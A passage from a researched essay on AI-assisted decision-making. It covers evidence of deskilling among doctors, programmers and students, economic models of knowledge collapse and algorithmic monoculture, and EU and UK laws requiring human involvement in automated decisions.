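| Success with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% (experienced), 39.5% (less experienced) | Rose for strong detectors |

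Chance alone is unlikely to explain the Polish fall, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection.

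With the AI on, these doctors had an adenoma detection rate of 25.3%, lower than before they had ever used it. Relying on the AI may have made them search less carefully even when it was running. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed, in which case part of the six-point fall has nothing to do with AI. Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, randomised trials have been comparing AI with doctors whose unaided performance had declined, and have exaggerated its benefit.

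Most of the fall also came from a few people. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the study. Among the 14 men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The centres that started with the highest rates tended to fall furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

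Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall, which Margondai and colleagues find difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because doctors found only about six advanced adenomas per 100 procedures, too few to reveal a modest decline. Advanced adenomas also tend to be larger, so a doctor whose skills had declined slightly might still see them.

Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, as if the doctors were waiting for it to point something out. That habit could persist when the AI is off.

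The Norwegian result fits this explanation. The Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without AI, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the time researchers measured them again. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival groups.

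However, the Norwegian study could have missed a real loss. Among its experienced doctors, the change was likely between a fall of about 5 points and a rise of about 2, so the loss could be nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to become dependent. The study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, although AI helps most with small growths, and a less careful doctor would probably start to miss those first.

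The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but their later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, a condition in which these doctors found relatively few polyps. The improvement disappeared after adjustment for such differences. Even so, a small loss from using AI could have cancelled out a gain from practice. About 17 months passed on average between these doctors' first and last phases, and doctors at that stage of their careers might be expected to improve in that time.

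The Japanese doctors alternated between aided and unaided work, as the Polish doctors did, and their unaided detection didn't fall, so alternating doesn't always cause harm. But Okumura and colleagues had no comparison group that never used AI, and three years of ordinary improvement could hide some loss of skill. The team also included developers of the AI system.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point to a more worrying result in the Japanese data, where doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of procedures without AI but only 0.7% of those with it. They suspect that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these percentages represent only 31 and 16 cancers. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to overlook them, and the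 team thinks unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier explanation. That is plausible because the study did not assign patients at random. Even if Henry and East are right, the AI would be doing harm while it was on rather than wearing down skill. But their criticism is another reason not to treat the adenoma detection rate as a full measure of skill.

These studies support temporary inattention more than lasting loss of skill. Differences in patients and workload might explain the Polish result even if neither occurred. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called the Polish study "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters about it.

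### Learning with the answers at hand

The evidence on novices is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

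The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary, but the paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

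More than half of these programmers had been coding for at least seven years and were new only to this library. The trial measured what participants learned in about half an hour, so it can't show whether they lost skills they already had.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four programmers who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. But the programmers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

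A larger trial on school mathematics supports the same conclusion. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students either ordinary practice, a chatbot that would supply answers, or an AI tutor that guided them through each problem (described in Tsipursky, 2026, *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*). Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than with ordinary practice. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never had it.

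AI can stop novices from learning, but it doesn't always. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-service agents and an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, and new and less skilled agents gained most. When it went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement, which suggests they had learned from the replies it proposed. The outages weren't a planned test of skill, and the study covered only one firm.

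Tsipursky's explanation is that an agent can edit a suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and use what they learn in the next chat. A student who copies an answer gets no such feedback. This would also explain why the guided tutor did less harm than the chatbot, though nobody has tested the explanation directly. Colonoscopy trainees can check each spot the AI highlights, so they might learn from it too. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later had better quality scores than those who had trained conventionally. But the study compared only six doctors, so individual differences between them may explain the result.

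### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Some effects appear too quickly for anyone to have lost a skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults a series of fraction problems. Some could get the answers from GPT-5, which the researchers took away without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. They also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11% for those who had worked alone.

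That comparison was flawed because the researchers dropped people who had solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI could help weak participants solve enough to stay in. In the second experiment, they selected people with a test before giving anyone access to the AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

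Adults don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had practiced more, which probably explains some of the gap, and those who had used it may have found it annoying to go back to working by hand. Participants weren't paid more for correct answers, so they had little reason to try hard. A bonus for correct answers on the last three problems would have helped show whether people couldn't solve them or didn't try.

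*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles asked for more help when it cost them less, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available. They may have done worse simply because weaker solvers asked for help more often.

Two other experiments come closer to decision-making. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people chose moves in a board game played on 64 squares. Those with AI advice averaged about 27 discs at the end, compared with 22 for those without. In later rounds without AI, the people who had received advice had no reliable advantage, but they rated their own success more highly than people who had never had help. If professionals make the same mistake, asking them whether their skills have declined won't reveal much.

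*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people used AI over several weeks to check whether claims were true. They were more accurate with its help, but over the weeks they became less accurate at judging new claims on their own immediately after using it. This might reflect a habit of relying on the AI that lasts for a while after the help ends, as may have happened with the Polish doctors.

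### The accountants who forgot

The clearest account of a lost skill involves older software. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish company whose accountants handled the accounting for clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. The accountants had to report these assets' yearly loss of value under one set of rules for the accounts and another for tax. A specialised program had done almost all of this work for years. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left most of the calculations to people.

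The accountants found that they no longer knew how to do the work. One with long experience at the company said she felt unsure how to do it at all. The accountants had to relearn it on the job, with a heavier workload than before.

Inattention is a poor explanation here. The accountants knew that the program had gone for good and were struggling to do the work properly, which mattered because mistakes in tax reporting can have legal consequences. But the evidence comes from interviews, and only three experienced accountants described this difficulty. Nobody had tested them before the program arrived, and they also had to get used to a new system. The researchers also give different figures for how long the company had used the program, more than a decade in the 2018 paper and seven years in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). Both are much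 longer than the few months in the Polish study, so the two cases may involve different processes.

According to the 2023 paper, workers and managers may both fail to notice that a skill is fading. As long as the program worked, the accounts were in order, so nobody had reason to ask whether the accountants could have produced them by hand.

None of these studies tested judges, loan officers or social workers. Solving fractions and answering a programming quiz are not decisions about a case, and fixed-asset accounts have right answers that an accountant can work out from the rules. Doctors performing colonoscopies do make decisions, such as whether to remove a growth, but the studies measured how often they found one. The customer-service agents had to decide what to tell each customer, and they seem to have learned from the machine. BancaMia's loan committees may also have learned from theirs,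 since they became as likely to settle files without a score as files with one. It would be rash to apply the school mathematics result to a judge who has ranked defendants for twenty years, but a new judge who sees a recommendation before every decision is more like Bastani's students.

### When does a lost skill matter?

Losing a skill is often harmless. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city ranked defendants worse than the algorithm did, so a court that followed the algorithm would lose little if those judges got out of practice at ranking. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that shares its title with the Polish study, adds that doctors may be reallocating their skills. If AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less effort watching for them and more making sure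 the camera has seen the whole bowel. A test of unaided detection would measure the decline in spotting growths but not any improvement in examining the bowel.

Where the unaided skill is still useful, its loss has to be set against what the aid adds. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in a share $b$ of procedures before they have the aid. With it they detect them in a share $a$, but their unaided rate decays to $d$. If the aid is missing in a share $q$ of procedures, the average is higher than before when

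$$a(1-q)+d\,q>b,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q<\frac{a-b}{a-d}.$$

With $b=28\%$, $a=36\%$ and $d=22\%$, the limit is 8/14, so the aid raises the average detection rate unless more than about 57% of procedures are done without it. A hospital whose AI breaks down one day in a hundred would have an average detection rate of almost 36%, and one that used it for only half its procedures would average 29%.

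The 28% and 22% are rounded from the Polish study, and the 36% assumes the gain of about 8 points found in a review of 20 randomised trials. The answer depends heavily on that gain. In the Polish study, detection with AI was only 25%, so on those figures average detection would stay below the original 28% however often doctors used the aid. If Budzyń and colleagues are right that the trials compared AI with doctors whose skills had already weakened, the 8 points should be added to 22%, not 28%. Detection with AI would then be 30%, and the aid would raise the average only if more than three quarters of procedures used it.

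This calculation treats all procedures alike, but a machine may fail on unusual cases, when the doctor's skill matters most. It also leaves out the skill doctors need to check the machine while it is on. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who also wrote to the journal about the Polish study, point out that current AI systems don't warn doctors when part of the bowel lining is hidden or when the camera is being withdrawn too fast. If doctors get careless about these things, the detection rate with the AI on will fall too. A drop in that rate from 36% to 32% would lower the limit from 57% to 40%.

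The most troubling result from Shen and Tamkin is that the AI group fell furthest behind the others at finding errors. A programmer who can't tell when an assistant's code is wrong has little real authority over it. An office could lose the ability to find errors without any fall in its average results until the machine began to make a new kind of mistake.

The calculation also doesn't allow for doctors who train with AI from the start, who may never reach 28% unaided. If they reached only 15%, the limit would be 38%, even if they did as well as other doctors with the AI on. Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that AI is likely to take over basic early-career tasks, and that without that experience the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding very well. People who train this way will later have to supervise trainees and judge whether a new system is good enough to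 buy. The chest X-ray experiment measured its AI against the opinions of five experienced specialists, and hospitals will need similar specialists to test later systems.

A hospital may not notice it is running short of such people. The fall in detection rates at the Polish centres was noticed only because they were in a trial that switched the AI off on some days. Where the AI is always on, a hospital has no current unaided detection rate to compare with the old one.

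## Can sensible individual reliance leave a society knowing less?

A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system. If the engineer also explains the fix on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, the explanation may save many strangers the same search. The engineer gains almost nothing from helping them, so he or she has little reason to consider that benefit when deciding how hard to work on the bug. Economists call a side effect like this an externality. If an AI system fixes the bug, the engineer is no worse off, but nobody writes the explanation that would have helped those strangers.

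A society could come to know less even if everyone who relied on AI was right to do so and nobody lost a skill they already had. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model of how large this loss of knowledge could be.

### How knowledge could collapse

In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the case, such as this patient's symptoms. Each makes the other more useful. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. The AI gives advice only about the case, so it replaces the part of the doctor's effort that benefits the doctor, and the contribution to general knowledge is lost too.

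Each person estimates one quantity that is the same for everyone and one that is specific to their case, and an estimate counts as right if it is close enough. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance. An estimate with precision $z$ is right with probability $G(z) = 2\Phi(\sqrt{z})-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are right, so a person can expect

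$$U = G(X)\,G(Y) - \frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}, \qquad Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \lambda_I e + \tau_A.$$

$X$ is the precision of general knowledge, and $Y$ is the precision of the person's knowledge of the case. $Y$ comes from what anyone would guess beforehand ($\sigma^2$ is how much cases vary), the person's effort $e$ (each unit adds $\lambda_I$ to $Y$), and the AI's advice (which has precision $\tau_A$). The last term of $U$ is the burden of effort, and $\alpha$, which is above 1, sets how steeply that burden rises with effort.

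General knowledge passes to the next group of people, or cohort, according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t} + \Sigma^2.$$

Here $t$ numbers the cohorts, $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, and $\lambda_G$ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds. $\Sigma^2$ is how much the world changes between cohorts, and these changes make old knowledge less useful. Without new effort, $X$ shrinks towards zero.

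No one person's effort noticeably changes $X$, so people choose $e$ only for what they learn about their own case. Greater general knowledge raises the payoff to this effort, and better AI advice lowers it. How sharply people respond depends on the elasticity of effort, $\varepsilon = 1/(\alpha-1)$, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%.

Knowledge can collapse to zero and stay there if the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is above 4. When $X$ is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to $X^2$, while the effort people choose is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 6 and $X$ halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter but the effort people choose falls to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

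If the elasticity is above 4, a moderately accurate AI creates a tipping point: a community keeps a good deal of its general knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. Past a critical level of AI accuracy, every community ends up with none. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI still erodes general knowledge, but even a small stock grows back to a stable level.

### An example with numbers

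Acemoglu and colleagues did not fit their model to data, so the numbers here only illustrate how the model behaves. Suppose a million people pool what they learn, the elasticity is 5 ($\alpha = 1.2$), $\Sigma^2$ is 0.25, and $\sigma^2$, $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_G$ are all 1. The table shows where a community that starts out well informed ends up.

| Precision of the AI's advice ($\tau_A$) | General estimate is right | Estimate about the case is right | Decision succeeds |
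|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 95% | 68% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 78% | 74% |
| 1 | 91% | 84% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 61% | 89% | 54% |
| 2 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

Effort reduces welfare very little in this example, so the last column is almost the same as welfare. It rises and then falls because improving advice that is already good adds less and less, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage as that knowledge becomes scarcer. The paper proves that, under a mild technical condition, welfare has a single peak whether or not the elasticity is above 4. The peak can be at zero, in which case any AI advice lowers long-run welfare.

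The harm takes time to appear. If a community that has never had AI starts getting advice with a precision of 2, the first cohort's success rate rises from 65% to 87%, because it still has the general knowledge that earlier cohorts built up. The rate then falls to 78%, 70%, 65% and 60% over the next four cohorts. Anyone in the fifth cohort who ignored the AI would do even worse. A trial that ended with the first cohort would show a large improvement.

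### A pause, a cap and better pooling

If more accurate advice can do harm, a regulator might want to limit its accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the best long-run policy, among those that eventually stabilize, has two phases. The regulator first blocks all AI advice until people's own efforts have rebuilt enough general knowledge. It then allows advice but caps its precision at the level where welfare peaks, which is close to 1 in the example. A community that still has enough general knowledge can skip the first phase.

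The paper understates the harm a pause would do in practice. It judges policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so the losses from any temporary pause do not count, even if patients get less accurate diagnoses while it lasts.

A cap would also be hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that a country ahead in AI has little interest in a treaty that limits it. They think caps are more realistic within single professions, some of which already restrict how their members give advice.

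The paper's other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, for instance through open repositories and professional networks. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. If ten million people instead of one million pooled their knowledge in the example, AI advice with a precision of 2 would lead to a 74% success rate rather than collapse. But this tenfold increase only raises the AI precision at which collapse becomes inevitable from about 1.5 to 2.2, so pooling would have to grow very fast to keep up with improving AI.

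Better pooling also needs funding. Fetzer argues in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop* that markets reward information about particular people and cases, which firms can sell, but give too little reward for checking and sharing knowledge that applies generally. Fetzer therefore wants public institutions that reward verification.

### Mentors, and machines that make discoveries

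In the model, everyone in a cohort is identical, and nobody's main job is to maintain general knowledge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real societies do have people in that role. Anthropologists have argued that humans live long past childbearing age partly because grandmothers help to feed and raise the young. Senior doctors and engineers similarly teach and correct others for reasons other than solving their own next case, so AI advice gives them less reason to stop.

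In the equation for general knowledge, mentors would add a fixed amount $s$ to each cohort's contribution:

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t + s} + \Sigma^2.$$

Robbins is right that general knowledge can no longer fall to zero with any positive $s$, but how much the mentors help depends on how much they add. In the example with a precision of 2, the success rate settles at 53% if $s$ is 0.1, which is still worse than having no AI, and at 73% if $s$ is 1.

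Future mentors must also come from today's novices. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models novices who learn unwritten skills by working beside experts. In the model, automating entry-level work raises output immediately but can lower later growth and welfare if it moves novices away from the best experts, even when firms hire as many novices as before. Including older generations in a model therefore doesn't guarantee a better outcome.

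AI could supply the extra knowledge itself, but the basic model assumes it doesn't. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's weakest assumption, citing AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Results from 2026 make the assumption look weaker still. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* In November, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

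Acemoglu and colleagues cover this possibility in an extension, using a term that works like $s$. They prove that for any given amount of AI-made knowledge, more accurate advice still leaves less general knowledge. But less general knowledge needn't mean worse decisions. If $s$ is 1 in the example, the success rate approaches 79% as the advice becomes perfect, higher than the best figure in the table. A stronger AI would probably also make more discoveries, so $s$ would grow along with $\tau_A$.

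How far this helps depends on the field. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. According to the paper, AI can produce real novelty under such conditions, but will probably produce less where checking is slow or costly. Hurricane forecasting is closer to mathematics, because forecasts can soon be compared with what the storm did. Results are much harder to check in child protection and sentencing. If social workers stopped thinking hard about why some families recover, an AI system would have few reliable results from which to learn the reasons.

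### How sharply do people cut back?

Nobody has directly estimated the elasticity on which the collapse depends. An elasticity of 4 would mean that a 10% fall in the payoff from effort cuts effort by about a third. Such a strong response seems unlikely in medicine or law, where training is compulsory and people can lose their licence for careless work. It is more plausible for voluntary work such as writing explanations for strangers. The threshold is 4 only if halving effort halves the contribution to general knowledge. If halving effort cut the contribution to a quarter, perhaps because only the hardest thinking produces anything new, an elasticity above 2 would be enough for a trap.

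Kallel and El Louadi propose studying firms or regions that adopt AI at different times and measuring how much people in each contribute publicly. They recommend tracking separately how many people stop contributing altogether, because they expect this to drive a collapse more than smaller contributions from those who stay. They acknowledge that such a study would measure how contributions respond to AI, not the elasticity in the model. The short-run response may also differ from the long-run one.

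The closest evidence comes from Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with similar platforms that ChatGPT should have affected less. This fits the model, but programmers may be having the same discussions in private chats or on company websites. The loss also depends on which questions disappeared, because a beginner's question that someone answered years ago adds little when asked again.

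In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in topics that Stack Overflow already covered well.

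These figures are shares of a shrinking total. If 1,000 questions a week became 200, the number of advanced ones would fall from 150 to 108 even as their share more than tripled. The figures show that easy questions declined faster than advanced ones, but they don't show whether the site now produces less new knowledge.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, compared who contributed in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more. Their answers became more like ChatGPT's, and the people asking were less likely to accept them. People who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers. These people are the site's closest equivalent to Robbins's grandmothers, so the decline is some evidence against the hope that mentors will keep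 mentoring anyway. But they may have answered less simply because there were fewer questions.

### One AI for everyone

Pooling helps in the collapse model partly because everyone's contribution counts equally. AI systems also pool knowledge, but they are trained on what people write, and people increasingly repeat AI output in their writing.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model this loop. Each person starts with one independent clue about some fact, and the best possible conclusion is the average of all the clues. People then repeatedly revise their beliefs by listening to those around them. Without AI they eventually agree, but usually on a somewhat wrong answer, because some people have more influence than others. With AI, person $i$'s belief $p_i$ changes according to

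$$p_i(t+1) = (1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t) + \beta_i\,a(t), \qquad a(t+1) = \rho\,a(t) + (1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(t).$$

$T_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$, $\beta_i$ is how much person $i$ relies on the AI, and $a$ is the AI's answer. The training weight $\alpha_i$ is how much person $i$'s beliefs count in the AI's training data (it is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the cost of effort). When $\rho$ is low, the AI updates quickly and follows current opinion closely.

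Suppose a large group and a small one mostly talk among themselves. The large group's views already have too much influence, and an AI trained mainly on them increases it. Giving the small group more weight in training can correct this when the groups are moderately separate, but can overshoot when they are very separate. A designer who doesn't know exactly who listens to whom therefore needs weights that beat having no AI across a variety of situations. Such weights exist if the AI updates slowly enough, but if it updates too quickly, no range of weights does this reliably.

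Several local systems, each trained on people who know about one topic, improve learning in all the situations considered. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. A hospital network might therefore have reason to keep separate tools for each specialty, even if one general tool scored a little better today. But nobody in this model gets new evidence after the start, so the result may not hold for an AI system that learns from patient outcomes.

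### When every firm uses the same algorithm

Sharing an algorithm can also cause harm without any feedback into training data. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, they may all refuse the same good applicants, as with the three banks that shared a credit model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse on average.

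In their model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose hires the runner-up on a list that may be wrong, whereas its own recruiter would have given it a fresh opinion on who is best.

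Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0. Recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The errors of both follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet the two hires are worth 2.47 in total when both firms use the algorithm and 2.48 when both use recruiters.

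The loss in this example is about half a percent, and later work suggests that large losses are unlikely when firms can choose whether to use a shared algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that offering firms such an algorithm can do only modest harm overall if they choose rationally. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. A much more accurate algorithm would also raise the total, since the two firms would then nearly always hire the two best people.

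Firms can reduce the harm further by taking each other's choices into account when they use the shared ranking. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), this can improve welfare drastically. If all the firms interview the applicants at the top, they compete for the same few people and ignore everyone else. A firm that considers the others' choices may instead interview someone lower on the list, which would give some applicants a chance they would not otherwise get.

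## Do laws that require a human protect the people decided about?

When banks use the same credit score and it wrongly rates an applicant as a bad risk, the applicant can't just try another bank, so someone has to change the decision. European law tries to help such people mainly by requiring a human to take part.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a welfare benefit is a legal effect, and having an online credit application refused automatically is a similarly significant one. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this restriction to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

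Article 22 makes an exception if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

### How much human involvement is enough?

A company could try to escape Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve" on every case. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, which require meaningful involvement rather than a token review. But token review is hard to detect from outside. If a manager signs every file but has time to examine only one in five, the signatures don't show which ones were examined.

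In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some scores that one company produces and another uses. After a bank refused her a loan, a German woman had asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general answer and said that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, but the court looked at who had real authority.

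It's unclear how strongly a lender must rely on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, but in most decision support the link between output and decision is less clear-cut. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. If regulators judged involvement by how often people disagree with the algorithm, those recommendations would look like mere advice, and organisations would have a reason to encourage overrides. Frequent overrides are evidence that people have power over decisions, but most of those judges made worse decisions than the algorithm.

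People also need to know how the system reached its answer. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In that case, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, a company that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

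### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only where no person took a meaningful part in the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, lending, welfare and the courts, even if a person makes every decision. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use the systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

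Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't mention the opposite error, automation neglect. Neglect was the bigger problem for the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment and for the recruiters who rejected a perfect AI's advice. Warning them about over-reliance might have made their decisions worse.

These rules were due to apply in August 2026. An agreement reached that May postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, partly so that technical standards would be ready first (Mediafax, *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării și interzice aplicațiile*). The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert).

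### Britain's looser rule

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it in February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A business can now automate significant decisions on the basis of its own legitimate interests, without a contract or consent, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decisions and give them a way to contest them, including a human review. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) stresses that a business without these safeguards would still be breaking the law.

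| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 | UK rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | High-risk systems, even when a person decides | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| Starting point | Forbidden, with three exceptions | Allowed if people can oversee the system | Allowed with safeguards, but stricter for sensitive data |
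| What the decision subject can demand | Human intervention and a chance to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions | Nothing directly | Information, human review and a chance to contest |
| Applies from | May 2018 | December 2027 for uses such as hiring | February 2026 |

The EU may loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company that relies on the contract exception currently has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if an employee could have made the decision. Under the proposal, the company could automate the decision even if an employee could make it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

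The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describe the Council's GDPR changes on matters such as coded personal data and the deadline for reporting data breaches. Neither mentions Article 22, so they leave open whether governments accept the Commission's version. In June, a joint draft report from two European Parliament committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November, as Gen Temizer Erdogan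 Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes. The existing Article 22 applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

### Uber's suspended drivers

Uber received the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. In 2020 the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority investigated. It fined the company €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026.

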